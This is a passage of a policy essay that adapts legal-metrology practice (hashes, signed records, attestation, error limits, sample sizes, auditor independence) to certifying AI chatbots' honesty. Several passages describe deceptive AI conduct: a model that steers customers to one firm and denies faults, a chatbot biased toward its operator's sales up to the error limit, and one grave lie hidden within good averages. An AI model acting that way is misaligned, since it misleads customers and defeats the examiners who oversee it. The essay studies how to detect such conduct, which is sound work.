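A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file of any size. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters, and changing a single weight in a model produces a different string. If an examiner records the hash on the day of the test and the developer's file gives the same hash a year later, the examiner can be practically certain that the file has not changed.

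OIML already describes this method for measuring instruments that contain a neural network. A version number identifies the network's structure, and a hash identifies its weights. The instrument logs a new hash every time the weights change, and the owner keeps a copy of each set of weights so that an inspector can ask for it later.

*Practical security of evidence for regulated artificial intelligence modules* describes a 2025 test of the method by Esche, Ho and colleagues at PTB, Germany's metrology institute. They used a small network that sorts pictures of vehicles into cars, lorries, buses and motorcycles, as speed cameras need to do because different vehicles may have different speed limits. The researchers retrained it four times, adding 1,000 pictures each time, and got an entirely new hash after each round. They also trained a network of the same structure to recognise horses and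 birds as well as vehicles. That network had the same structural identifier as the original, and its hash looked no more different from the original's than the hashes from routine retraining did.

A hash therefore detects every change in the weights but does not show whether the change matters. It can still distinguish a new model from new hardware, which the hourly checks of Chauvin and colleagues cannot do. If the service's answers shift while the hash stays the same, the cause lies outside the weights. The hash would also reveal compression, even when the developer considers the compressed model equivalent to the original.

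Esche and colleagues were concerned about how much storage the method requires. One copy of their smaller network, with about 1.15 million parameters, took up 93 megabytes, and the total grows with every update and every device that learns on its own. A hosted language model needs fewer copies, because all its customers can share one set of weights. At one or two bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs one or two terabytes per version. Nine versions a year would need at most 18 terabytes, and storing them costs very little compared with running the model.

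### A signed record of the configuration

A fuller record would also cover the rest of the configuration, including the instructions, the tools and the amount of reasoning before each reply. The retailer could calculate one hash for the whole record and sign it digitally, using a private key that only the retailer holds. Anyone with the matching public key could then check the signature. OIML notes that a signer cannot later deny having signed.

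The retailer could do this without publishing its instructions. It could publish the hash and, on request, show the text to an inspector, who could confirm that the text produced that hash. The developer and the hosting company could sign their own parts of the record, so that each would be answerable for what it controls.

To protect the history of such records, a company can chain them. Kamada (2026), in *Preserving Legal-Metrology Integrity in AI-Assisted Logging*, describes a chain on a Japanese recycling line, where cameras and an AI identify each object and a verified scale weighs it. Each record holds the image, the weight, the time and the evidence that image and weight belong to the same object. In simplified form, the hash of record *i* is

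*h*ᵢ = *H*(record *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *H* is the hash function. Because each hash depends on the one before, an edit to an old record changes every later hash. Anyone who has kept a later hash can then detect the edit.

Kamada points out that chaining detects tampering but does not prevent it. For legal purposes the chain also needs signatures, properly managed keys, a trusted clock and an anchor outside the system. An examiner could provide that anchor by storing the latest hash from the retailer's log at the end of each month.

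The record must also include more than version numbers, which would not have shown the drifting tools in the ProbeID experiment. For a tool that the retailer doesn't control, the record should include what the tool returned in each conversation.

### Proof that a given model wrote the answer

A hash and a signed record describe files and settings, but they do not establish that the certified model produced the reply on the customer's screen. To establish that, the computer running the model has to provide evidence about itself, a process engineers call attestation.

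In OIML's example of remote inspection, the inspector's computer sends the instrument a random number. The instrument calculates a checksum from its program code and that number, and the inspector's computer compares the result with what the approved code should give. Because the number is new each time, the result describes the instrument at that moment. In another example, a security chip verifies the program that starts the computer, that program verifies the operating system, and the operating system verifies the measuring software.

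A hosting company could extend this to a language model by using processors with a protected area. The processor would calculate hashes of the model and its software as it loaded them, and sign them with a key built into the chip. If the signature also covered the question and the answer, the customer would have a receipt showing which configuration produced the answer. OIML already describes a similar receipt for measurements displayed on a phone, where a bar code next to the result contains a signature that anyone can check.

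Attestation of this kind would be stronger evidence than a hash alone, because it concerns the answer the customer actually received. The customer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, but the manufacturer, unlike the retailer, has no stake in selling kettles. Attestation would also be harder to provide, because a large model runs on many processors at once, and all of them and the links between them have to be protected. If any of the instructions reach the model from an unprotected computer, the receipt must also include a hash of those instructions. Even then, the receipt would show only where the answer came from, so a false answer from a certified model could still carry a valid signature.

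### Tests by outsiders

Many customers and researchers pay for a model by name and receive only text, with no access to the weights, the logs or the processors. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could save money by serving a cheaper model under the advertised name. A researcher who believed they were using the advertised model might then publish invalid findings. An outsider can only look for statistical differences between the replies and what the advertised model would write.

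Where the provider reveals output probabilities, the hourly check by Chauvin and colleagues is a cheap way to detect changes to the model. Without those probabilities, an outsider needs many more replies and has to allow for legitimate differences between providers. They may choose different settings for randomness or repetition, or add a default system prompt, and each choice alters the text.

*API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes legitimate settings from the substitution of a different model by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. A legitimate setting shifts the whole batch of replies together, while a different model produces individual replies that remain unusual for the advertised model whatever level of randomness the tester assumes. The test therefore uses the most surprising replies rather than the average.

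The experimenters collected 143,955 responses from 26 honest services, each offering Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and from six substitute models. Substitution is hardest to detect when a provider sends only some requests to the substitute, because no single reply reveals it. If the provider diverts a tenth of requests, about 20 of 200 replies come from the wrong model. *API-TAIL* reports that competing tests had zero power to detect a substitution of that size with 200 requests once they had to accept the same range of legitimate settings. A published detection rate therefore means little unless the test also passes honest providers that use different settings.

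Two hundred short requests cost little, but the tester must also calculate how likely the advertised model would be to write each reply. Anyone can do this for Qwen and Gemma, whose weights are public, but for a closed model the tester would need the developer's help.

In a different approach to monitoring from outside, Esche and colleagues trained a second network to predict the vehicle classifier's answers. It was set to raise a warning if the accuracy of these predictions fell more than 3 per cent below the starting level. It raised no warning during the four rounds of retraining. When the researchers switched to the network that also recognised horses and birds, accuracy fell below 40 per cent, which triggered a warning. But there was no warning when they replaced the original with a network that did the same job with layers twice as wide.

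The missing warning may be acceptable for a speed camera, where the authorities mainly care whether the camera still classifies vehicles correctly, but it would be a failure for a customer who had paid for a particular model. The monitor also needs about as much computing power as the system it checks, though it can run intermittently. Esche and colleagues think image classification suits the method unusually well, and that using a general-purpose model as the monitor is not yet feasible.

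Results from such tests are a reason to inspect but would rarely be enough to punish anyone. If inspectors tested 500 honest services every month with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, they would wrongly suspect about five each time. They could clear those services quickly if they had signed configuration records to check.

These tests also don't match the purpose of a certificate of faithful reporting. *API-TAIL* deliberately treats a default system prompt as a legitimate variation, since the customer still receives the advertised model, but a new prompt may be the change that matters most to the customer buying a kettle.

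### Unchanged is not the same as honest

If an inspector seals a scale that reads 50 grams heavy, it will still read 50 grams heavy with the seal intact, so a seal is only as useful as the test before it. WELMEC separates the two in its guidance, which covers software protection and leaves most performance requirements to specialist groups for each kind of instrument.

The same is true of every AI counterpart described above. The model that secretly steered business customers towards Bird Labs would have a valid hash, signature and attestation. Customers could use these to confirm that they were using exactly the model that gave false denials.

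Examiners of ordinary instruments have some protection against missed faults because OIML forbids hidden or undocumented functions, and manufacturers must also submit the source code for the instruments that WELMEC ranks as riskiest. Even with every weight of a language model, an examiner can't list its functions as they might from source code. Sealing a model therefore preserves any fault that the honesty tests missed, although it also ensures that examiners can later run a better test on the same model.

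A change outside the weights causes the opposite problem. If the retailer adds a sentence telling the model not to discuss defects, the weights and their hash stay the same, but a log of the full configuration would show the new sentence. If the retailer never adds the manufacturer's safety notice to the documents, the log has no change to record and the configuration remains as certified. An inspector would find the gap only by comparing the documents with the notices manufacturers have published.

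### Which part of the service to seal

Sealing everything would be impractical for many instruments, since a modern shop scale may share a computer with stock control and advertising. The European directive therefore requires that the software critical to measurement be identifiable, and that other software not influence it improperly. OIML calls the critical part "legally relevant". The rest can change freely, provided it communicates with the legally relevant part only through a protective interface, which is software that accepts a fixed list of documented commands, each with a defined effect, and discards everything else.

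Metrologists have mostly used this division to keep AI away from the measurement. On Kamada's recycling line, data passes only from the scale to the recording system, so the AI cannot affect the scale's reading. The system stores that reading unaltered and labels any weight that the AI has estimated from a picture. Thiel (2025), in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology*, would treat a general-purpose AI module the same way if it is not part of the legally relevant software. Thiel found in July 2025 that AI in measuring instruments was still rare. In one early use, German smart-meter gateways had begun to log possible measurement failures for a person to judge.

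When the AI does contribute to the measurement, the rules depend on what it can change. Thiel distinguishes settings that are the same in every instrument of a type from those that belong to one device, such as its calibration. A network may adjust the device-specific settings as it learns, without a new certificate, if the manufacturer planned for this and the instrument logs each change. Adding a layer to the network may count as a substantial modification and require recertification. OIML also wants the display to show that a learning module contributed to the result.

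Applying this allowance for learning to a chatbot would be risky. A vehicle classifier has a handful of possible answers, and an inspector can test them all again. Training a language model further on one subject may change its answers about another, as Kaplan's experiment with medical advice suggested, so a log of new hashes would be a poor substitute for a new test.

A language model is also hard to divide internally. The retailer's instructions, the product documents and the customer's question all reach it as text, and any of that text may affect any part of the answer. A protective interface requires a list of permitted inputs and the effect of each, and nobody can write such a list for sentences. OIML treats all of the software as legally relevant when it cannot be separated. The certificate for a chatbot that answers in its own words would therefore have to cover the model, instructions,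 tools and filters together, and an edit to any of them would have to be logged.

The retailer could still separate part of the service from the model. A small conventional program could look up the safety notices for whichever kettle the customer was viewing and display them word for word in a separate panel. An inspector could test that program completely and seal it with a hash, while the retailer changed the chatbot as often as it liked. OIML's rule for shared displays would be suitable here, as it requires the legally relevant information to be always readable and clearly distinct from everything else on the screen.

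With this arrangement, the customer would learn about the dangerous switch even if the chatbot denied it. It would also work for guarantee terms and order status, but not for questions that no stored record answers, where the reply depends on the whole service.

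## How much error to allow, and how many tests prove compliance

A panel that copies safety notices word for word can be right every time, but a chatbot that answers in its own words will sometimes be wrong, and its certificate has to state how often. No scale is exact either, so lawmakers have long had to decide how much error to allow.

### Accuracy classes

The European directive on non-automatic weighing instruments, which covers shop scales, defines four accuracy classes, from I (the most precise) to IIII (the least). A grocer's scale normally belongs to class III. A common model weighs up to 15 kilograms in steps of 5 grams, and its error limit rises with the load.

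| Load | Limit at verification | Limit in use |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2.5 kg | 2.5 g | 5 g |
| Over 2.5 kg and up to 10 kg | 5 g | 10 g |
| Over 10 kg and up to 15 kg | 7.5 g | 15 g |

The limit is much stricter for heavy loads when measured as a percentage of the load. The 7.5 grams of error allowed at 15 kilograms is 0.05 per cent, but the 2.5 grams allowed at 100 grams, the smallest load this scale should weigh, is 2.5 per cent. Goods sold in small amounts, such as saffron, therefore need a scale of a higher class.

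The European Union's Measuring Instruments Directive, *Directive 2014/32/EU* (2014), assigns systems for measuring liquids to accuracy classes by use. The class number is the percentage error allowed on quantities of two litres or more. Pipelines belong to class 0.3, petrol pumps to 0.5, most systems for liquefied gas under pressure to 1.0, and systems for liquids colder than −153 °C to 2.5. The classes seem to reflect both the money at stake and the difficulty of the measurement. Even a small percentage of a pipeline's flow is worth a great deal, and very cold liquids are hard to measure accurately even with expensive equipment.

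The directive also gives each part of a measuring system a share of the permitted error. In a class 0.5 system, the meter alone may be wrong by only 0.3 per cent, and the calculator by a tenth of the system's limit. A certifier of AI could similarly hold the bare model to a stricter limit than the retailer's finished service, because the retailer's documents and instructions will add errors.

### Why limits are wider in use

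The error limits for a scale double once it is in service. OIML intends the wider limits to cover normal wear until the next verification, which may be years away. Doubling is common, but some instruments' limits widen by a factor of 1.5 and others' do not change. Handbook 44 (Baucom et al.) applies the stricter limits to a device that an official tests for the first time within 30 days of its entering service or having a major overhaul, and the wider limits after that.

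A model's weights do not wear, so wear is a poor reason to allow an AI service more error in use than at certification. If the limit were 1 per cent at certification and 2 per cent in use, a retailer could pass the examination and then edit the service's instructions until its error rose to 2 per cent. A single limit would remove that incentive. Certifiers could allow for changes in customers' questions by setting a separate limit for each subject.

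### Who bears the risk of a wrong verdict

An inspector's measurement is also uncertain. Under the principle of shared risk, the inspector ignores this uncertainty when deciding whether a scale passes, provided it is as small as the regulations require. If the limit is 5 grams, a scale that the inspector measures as reading 4.9 grams high passes and one measured at 5.1 grams high fails, even though the true error of either may be on the other side of the limit. Buyers and sellers therefore share the risk of a wrong verdict.

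OIML defends the principle on practical grounds. If inspectors allowed for uncertainty, the effective limit would change with the conditions of each test, and courts would find that hard to accept. OIML acknowledges that the international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires the opposite.

For certain less accurate reference standards, Baucom and colleagues replace the normal limit with the uncertainty of the reference plus two-thirds of the normal limit. If the uncertainty is one-third of the normal limit, the limit stays the same. If it is two-thirds, the most they permit, the limit grows by a third, which favours the device's owner.

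Tests of AI often fail the condition for sharing risk, because a modest sample gives only a rough idea of how often something rare happens. Suppose the limit on false answers is 1 per cent and an examiner checks 400 conversations. At 95 per cent confidence, finding no false answers shows that the service complies and finding nine or more shows that it does not, but finding between one and eight proves neither. An examiner who ignored the uncertainty, as inspectors of scales do, would pass the service with up to four false answers.

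A better rule would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the service's status. The company would have to show that its error rate is below the limit to obtain a certificate, and the inspector would have to show that the rate is above the limit to withdraw one.

### Soft fraud at the petrol pump

A seller can exploit any limit on error. In the soft fraud that OIML describes, a repairer sets every pump in a filling station to under-deliver by close to the 0.5 per cent limit. A driver who pays for 50 litres may receive a quarter of a litre less, which nobody would notice. OIML describes a major fuel distributor that did this at its stations six months after their last verification, a year and a half before the next was due.

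OIML estimates that a 0.5 per cent error in fuel pumps would transfer 300 millionths of GDP a year from Czech consumers to fuel distributors, and assumes a similar figure for other developed countries. It says this is roughly ten times what those countries spend on their national metrology systems, but the spending it cites is 40 to 70 millionths of GDP, which makes the ratio between four and eight. The estimate, which implies fuel sales worth 6 per cent of GDP, is also an upper limit because it assumes that every distributor sets every pump to the full 0.5 per cent error.

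The wider limits for instruments in use make the problem worse. Between verifications, inspectors usually allow a pump twice the normal error, so an owner who expects only these checks could shortchange customers by nearly 1 per cent. The Czech authorities responded by asking inspectors, in an internal guide, to apply narrower limits when a pump had been adjusted. OIML thought this half-hearted because no legislation supported it.

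The European Union's directive addresses the direction of errors as well as their size. It requires that a system for measuring liquids "shall not exploit the MPEs [maximum permissible errors] or systematically favour any party". But the directive regulates instruments as they come onto the market, and an owner can commit soft fraud long afterwards.

Handbook 44's rule against errors that predominantly favour the business applies for as long as a device is in service. Baucom and colleagues apply it to each type of equipment as well as to the equipment as a whole, so a shop cannot use fair scales to excuse biased petrol pumps. The rule gives no figure for "predominantly", but probability can help in judging whether a pattern of errors is due to chance. If each of eight pumps were independently as likely to err in one direction as the other, there would be a 1 in 256 chance that all eight favoured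 the owner.

### Which way a chatbot's errors fall

An AI service can commit soft fraud without a repairer adjusting it. If a certificate allows false answers to 1 per cent of questions about defects, and training has rewarded the model for sales, the model may give false answers that favour the retailer almost up to that limit. With a million such questions a year, it could mislead nearly 10,000 customers and still comply.

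An examiner should therefore record whom each false answer favours. Suppose that 30 of 40 false answers favour the operator. If each error were equally likely to favour either side, 30 or more would favour the operator only about 0.11 per cent of the time. The examiner would have good reason to reject the service even if 40 errors were within the limit. As with the American rule for pumps, nobody would have to prove that the operator intended the bias.

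The calculation is fair only if the questions allow errors both for and against the retailer. If every test kettle has a dangerous fault, a false answer will nearly always be a denial of the fault, which favours the retailer. The examiner should include an equal number of kettles that a notice declares safe, for which a false answer would lose the retailer a sale.

Matched pairs would be a more sensitive test. The examiner could attach the same invented safety notice to the retailer's own brand of kettle and to a rival brand that earns the retailer less. Careless reading should affect both brands equally, so the examiner would count only the pairs in which the model reported the fault for one brand and left it out for the other. If there were 12 such pairs and the model left out the own-brand fault in 11 of them, a result at least that lopsided in that direction would occur by chance about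 0.3 per cent of the time.

Bias becomes harder to detect as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to count. Finding 40 false answers takes about 4,000 conversations at an error rate of 1 per cent and 40,000 at 0.1 per cent. An examiner could pool results from many retailers that use the same model, which would reveal a bias from the developer's training sooner. But pooling could also hide one dishonest retailer among many honest ones.

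### Classes for questions

An AI certificate could have classes based on the harm that a false answer would do. The limits below are only illustrations.

| Class | Typical questions | Limit on false or misleading answers | Tests needed if none fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safety notices, doses of medicine | 0.01% | 29,956 |
| B | Guarantees, refunds, insurance cover | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| C | Delivery dates, product features | 1% | 299 |

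One service could hold certificates in several classes. The kettle retailer's chatbot might qualify in class C for deliveries but not in class A for safety notices, in which case it would have to refer customers to the notice itself. Unlike the rules for very cold liquids, these classes don't allow larger errors where accuracy is harder to achieve, because a looser limit would not make a model's inaccurate answers about medicine, for example, any safer.

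### The number of tests

OIML asks authorities to set the maximum permissible error, the minimum percentage of measurements that must fall within it, and the confidence level. For a chatbot, each answer either passes or fails, so the percentage and the confidence level determine the number of tests.

If a service gives false answers at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests find none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent when *p* is at the limit, so

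*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. The last column of the table comes from this formula, and 3/*p* is a good approximation. A limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many tests.

A rule that allows no failures often rejects good services. A service with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the class C limit, would get through 299 tests without a failure only 22 per cent of the time. Even a service with a rate of 0.1 per cent would fail about one time in four. The examiner can allow one failure in 473 tests, or two in 628, and still give customers the same protection. To give the service with a rate of 0.5 per cent about an 80 per cent chance of passing, the examiner needs to run roughly 1,950 tests and allow up to 12 failures.

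A pass is weaker evidence of compliance if a company can repeat the test and report only its best result. A service exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test by luck, but a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one of 20. The certifier should therefore register every attempt in advance and count them all.

The arithmetic also holds only if the tests are independent and come from real use. Ten questions about one kettle may succeed or fail together because they depend on the same document. If answers about the same product have a correlation of 0.2, asking questions in groups of ten divides the effective number of tests by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 299 tests would then count as only about 107 independent ones, which would support a limit of 2.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. An examiner learns more by asking one question about each of many products.

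Mistakes by the judge that marks the answers matter too. If the judge misses one false answer in five, the examiner needs 373 clean results instead of 299. Nobody will check the lies it missed, but a person can review the few answers it flags and clear any honest ones.

The full class A test takes 29,956 conversations, which automated examiners could hold at modest cost. But a service that changed every six weeks and repeated the test each time would need about 260,000 conversations a year. Evans and colleagues foresaw in 2021 that measuring rare falsehoods would take thousands of inputs, too many for people to assess by hand.

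### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that AI regulation lacks numerical limits of this kind. They find that none of the European, Chinese or American rules defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. They propose certifying systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs the certificate covers. Levy and Perl treat this as a value judgment, like setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for faster travel. Engineers then test whether the system's probability of failure is within the limit.

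The range of inputs must include ordinary variations in wording. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time after minor changes to the prompt. A test with one fixed wording could easily miss this switching.

The tests use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. Given a picture of a pedestrian, RoMA produces many slightly altered copies and records the network's confidence in its highest-scoring wrong answer for each. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, transforming them mathematically if necessary. If they do, RoMA uses the curve to estimate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even when such failures are too rare to appear in the sample. gRoMA repeats this for randomly chosen pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling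 error. On small aviation networks of about 300 neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact answers and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for an exact count.

The method's main weakness for chatbots is its assumption that scores follow a bell curve. When researchers changed single characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, language models' scores often failed the check for this. Levy and Perl report a comparison in which the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values, but they accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds.

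A bigger problem for certifying honesty is that gRoMA starts only from inputs that the system classifies correctly. It then measures how stable those answers are. A chatbot that denied a kettle's fault however the customer phrased the question would be stable. RoMA and gRoMA could help show that a truthful answer stays the same when the question is reworded, but the examiner would first have to establish that the answer was truthful.

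The margin for sampling error, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, is also very cautious. With no failures, the inequality requires

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*p*²)

tests, where *α* is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. For a limit of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, that is 14,979 tests, fifty times as many as the exact formula. Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an automatic braking system and adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. If one counted each test as an hour, the inequality would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ of them for 99 per cent confidence. Their example is a proof of concept, and they have yet to certify a real braking system.

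A chatbot's certifier could still adopt the first stage, with its public decision about acceptable failure, and count false answers directly in the second. Levy and Perl's risk budget would also be useful. It multiplies the failure rate in each condition, such as glare or a scratched lens, by how often that condition occurs, then adds the results and requires the total to stay within the limit. For a chatbot, the conditions would be subjects of conversation.

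### Checking stated confidence

A certificate of faithful reporting also has to cover the confidence that a model expresses. Calibration is only part of this, but checking it can take far more tests than a count of false answers. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derived a limit on how precisely anyone can estimate a model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Leaving aside constants, the uncertainty that remains in the worst case is

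(*Lε*/*m*)^(1/3)

where *m* is the number of randomly drawn answers that someone has marked right or wrong, *ε* is the share of wrong answers, and *L* describes how sharply the gap can change as confidence rises. To estimate the calibration error to within *δ*, an examiner therefore needs about *Lε*/*δ*³ marked answers. Halving *δ* takes eight times as many.

With *L* = 1, an error rate of 5 per cent and a precision of two percentage points, the formula gives 6,250 marked answers. Wang extends this to a medical system that must be well calibrated for each of ten groups of patients, the smallest of which makes up 5 per cent of the population:

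10 × 0.05 / (0.05 × 0.02³) = 1,250,000

The three large public collections of chest X-rays that Wang uses for comparison contain about 707,000 labelled images, so Wang concludes that this standard cannot be met.

That conclusion depends on drawing a separate random sample for each group. A single random sample of 125,000 patients would include about 6,250 from the smallest group and at least as many from every other. The X-ray collections are large enough for that. An examiner who could select patients by group would need only about 62,500. The figure of 1.25 million therefore overstates what a regulator would need, even if the formula for a single group is right.

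The formula also assumes that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence and that most of the model's confidence scores lie near its actual accuracy. Wang proved upper and lower bounds that match except for a logarithmic factor. *L* has to be estimated, and Wang's estimates for real models ranged from 1 to 5, which could multiply the number of answers needed by five.

Wang summarises the result as "better models are harder to audit", but this is true only if the examiner demands more precision as the model improves. For a fixed *δ*, a model with a lower error rate needs fewer marked answers. If *δ* has to shrink with the error rate, the number grows as *L*/*ε*². A model that is wrong 1 per cent of the time then needs 10,000 marked answers, and one that is wrong 0.1 per cent of the time needs a million. Showing that the rate of false answers is below 0.1 per cent takes only 2,995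 answers.

Wang calculates that for one version of Llama tested on MMLU, a set of 14,042 exam questions, differences in calibration below about 2.6 percentage points are indistinguishable from noise. For accuracy, the threshold is about 0.6 points.

Every method of measuring calibration requires checking the answers against the facts. A well-calibrated model and a badly calibrated one may give the same answers with the same confidence, so only the facts can distinguish them. Wang proved that any estimate made without the facts can be wrong by 50 percentage points or more. This applies to an AI judge that sees only the questions and answers, but not to one that can look up the facts in the safety notice.

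Wang shows that an examiner who chooses which levels of confidence to test needs only about *ε*/*δ*² answers, which is 125 instead of 6,250 in the simple example. An examiner who plants invented notices can do something similar by giving each notice a different failure rate, such as 10, 40 or 90 per cent, and does not have to pay a doctor to label an X-ray.

Wang also finds that the number of marked answers needed to check calibration can grow exponentially when each AI component feeds its output to the next. In the worst case, ten steps with *L* = 2 would need 1,024 times as many as one step. Counting false answers avoids this growth because it uses only the final reply, just as legal control of a scale ends at the figure the customer sees. So 299 replies with no false answers are equally strong evidence however many components produced them.

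### One grave lie

All these rates count every false answer equally. That is reasonable for grams, because a shopper who loses three grams on Monday and gains three on Friday is no worse off over the week. But a thousand accurate answers about deliveries don't compensate a customer who is burned by a kettle after the chatbot denied that the kettle had a fault.

Evans and colleagues show how a good average can conceal a serious lie. Suppose a system says it is 90 per cent sure of each of ten statements, nine of them clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but it has slightly understated its confidence in nine truths and seriously misled the listener about the tenth statement, perhaps deliberately. They compare it to a person who earns trust by being scrupulously truthful and then tells one high-stakes lie. They also warn that if certifiers score a system by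 the share of its claims that are false, a company can improve the score by having the system state more obvious truths.

Separate limits answer much of this objection. If safety notices account for 5 per cent of customers' questions, an overall limit of 1 per cent would let the model answer a fifth of them falsely, provided it got everything else right. The same model would fail the class A limit, however accurate it was about deliveries. Evans and colleagues suggest giving severe falsehoods extra weight in an average, but this helps less because enough true answers about minor matters can still dilute the result.

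Measuring law also requires that some large errors be stopped rather than averaged. If an electromagnetic disturbance changes a fuel pump's reading by more than a set amount, the European Union's directive forbids the pump to continue and deliver a false total. One permitted design recovers the last reliable reading and cuts off the flow. Similarly, a chatbot could stop answering and display the safety notice whenever a separate check found that its reply contradicted the notice.

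Separate limits give much weaker protection against rare lies told when the stakes are highest. If a model tells such a lie in one conversation in a million, 29,956 random tests have only a 3 per cent chance of including one. The examiner has to search for these lies deliberately, using scenarios in which the truth would seriously harm the operator. Evans and colleagues recommend this kind of search alongside average rates. It can find a grave lie but cannot measure how common such lies are, and finding none is only weak evidence that the model doesn't tell them.

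They also doubt that any system could avoid negligent falsehoods on every possible input, since models behave erratically on some of them. A rule that withdrew the certificate after any serious error would therefore leave few services certified. A narrower rule could separate mistakes from deception. A confused reply to a garbled question would count towards the class A rate. But if the model told a customer there was no fault, then correctly listed the safety notice about that fault when an examiner asked, that single case would be enough to open an investigation, whatever the rate.

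## Who should inspect, and who should pay

Some countries have public officials check scales and fuel pumps, while others leave this to private firms. OIML describes three national models for checking instruments in use. The models differ in who pays for the check, which partly determines who is responsible when an instrument turns out to be wrong.

### Three models and a private variant

In the German model, owners must pay a public authority to verify their instruments at fixed intervals, and the same authority carries out surveillance in between. Taxpayers bear little of the cost, but the law can't fairly hold owners solely responsible for a fault after making them pay for an official check. The model also produces little data on how instruments perform, because owners press for low fees and the authority then cuts any test that isn't essential.

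In the American model, officials also visit at fixed intervals but charge nothing, on the argument that owners shouldn't have to subsidise public protection. The owner alone is responsible for keeping the scale within the law. OIML considers this model ideal for making hard decisions impartially and nearly ideal for collecting data. But a budget cut can cripple the service, and limits on staff and salaries make it hard to motivate officers.

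The Dutch model drops periodic verification. A government agency or a nominated private body carries out risk-based inspections at public expense, and verification is compulsory only after a repair or a broken seal. Owners are again solely responsible for keeping their instruments accurate and may do so however they like. But inspectors apply the error limits for instruments in use, which are wider than those applied at verification, so customers may face larger errors than they would with regular verification.

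Many countries have changed the German model by licensing private firms to verify instruments for a fee. When OIML wrote in 2011, France and Sweden had handed all verification to private firms, while Germany, the Czech Republic and Slovakia had kept verification of scales, fuel pumps and taximeters public. Private verification makes it less clear who is responsible for a faulty instrument. If an inspector finds a bad pump months after its last check, the owner and the verifier can each blame the other. OIML thinks this makes supervision ineffective.

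### Why a competing verifier may serve the owner

OIML's main objection to private verifiers is that competition pushes them to please the pump owners, who choose the verifier and pay the bill. An owner gains much more from a verifier who lets every pump be set slightly in the station's favour than from one who charges lower fees. Suppose a station sells 4 million litres a year at €1.50 a litre. An error of 0.5 per cent is worth €30,000 a year, whereas a fifth off a verification bill of €1,000 saves €200. A strict verifier would therefore lose customers to a lenient one, even if every pump stayed within the legal limit.

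OIML concludes that only a monopoly, held by an authority or a body linked to local government, can control this behaviour. It compares this arrangement with accreditation, where countries already give one national body a monopoly for similar reasons.

The reasoning about incentives is sound, but the evidence for a monopoly is weak. OIML's main example of soft fraud, by a major fuel distributor, comes from the Czech Republic, where verification of fuel pumps had remained a public monopoly, so the monopoly did not prevent the fraud. OIML also mentions a case involving weighing instruments in France, where private firms verified them, but gives no details.

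Failure rates for the same instrument under both arrangements could help settle the question. OIML reports rates for Australian production instruments and Czech water meters, but these don't allow that comparison.

A raw failure rate may reveal little about who inspects well, as a Slovenian check of drinking glasses and other serving measures shows. For a batch of 5,000, inspectors tested 125, accepting the batch if no more than 5 failed and rejecting it if 9 or more did. If 6 to 8 failed, they tested another 125 and accepted the batch if no more than 12 failed in total. Ten of the 17 products failed, mainly because people disagreed about how to read a curved liquid surface against the filling line. Comparisons between public and private examiners of AI would be just as misleading if the examiners used different judges to mark the answers.

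### Choosing and paying an AI auditor

AI developers have even more control over their examiners than filling stations do. Kalkar and colleagues report that outside evaluations mostly happen when a developer volunteers for or commissions one. Developers have limited what evaluators could see and given them very little time. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, arguing that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. That claim overlooks the US government's tests under voluntary agreements, though those also need the developer's consent.

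Kalkar and colleagues draw a warning from credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors relied on ratings that hid the risk of the underlying mortgages.

Leading AI developers and the Trump administration have endorsed self-regulation in a voluntary accord, and people who sell audits have objected. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need protection from competitors who undercut them by doing the work badly. Both writers would gain from rules that kept cheaper rivals out, but OIML makes the same complaint.

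The two main alternatives are the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, and the scheme that Kalkar and colleagues propose. The bill covers only catastrophic risk, but its rules for independent verification organizations (IVOs) could be adapted to cover honesty.

| Question | FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers | Kalkar and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner? | The developer, from licensed IVOs | An independent fund administrator |
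| Who pays? | The developer, as the IVO's client | Companies, through a compulsory common fund |
| Who may see the model and records? | The IVO, under security rules the developer sets | The IVO, with an arbitrator to settle disputes |
| Who publishes? | The developer, with redactions | Every evaluation produces a public statement |
| Who can stop the product? | The Secretary of Commerce | Regulators and courts, using the IVO's findings |

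The bill sets stricter financial rules for the separate auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework than it does for IVOs. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. For IVOs, the bill leaves most of the detail to later regulations, which must cover conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. None of these provisions stops a developer from replacing a strict examiner with a more lenient one.

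The common fund is meant to prevent that. IVOs would bid for each job by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would choose among the qualified bidders. The company could object to an examiner who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the skills, but could not pick its own. The fund would pay the IVO as it completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. IVOs could not sell the company advice on fixing problems, for much the same reason that scale inspectors should not repair scales.

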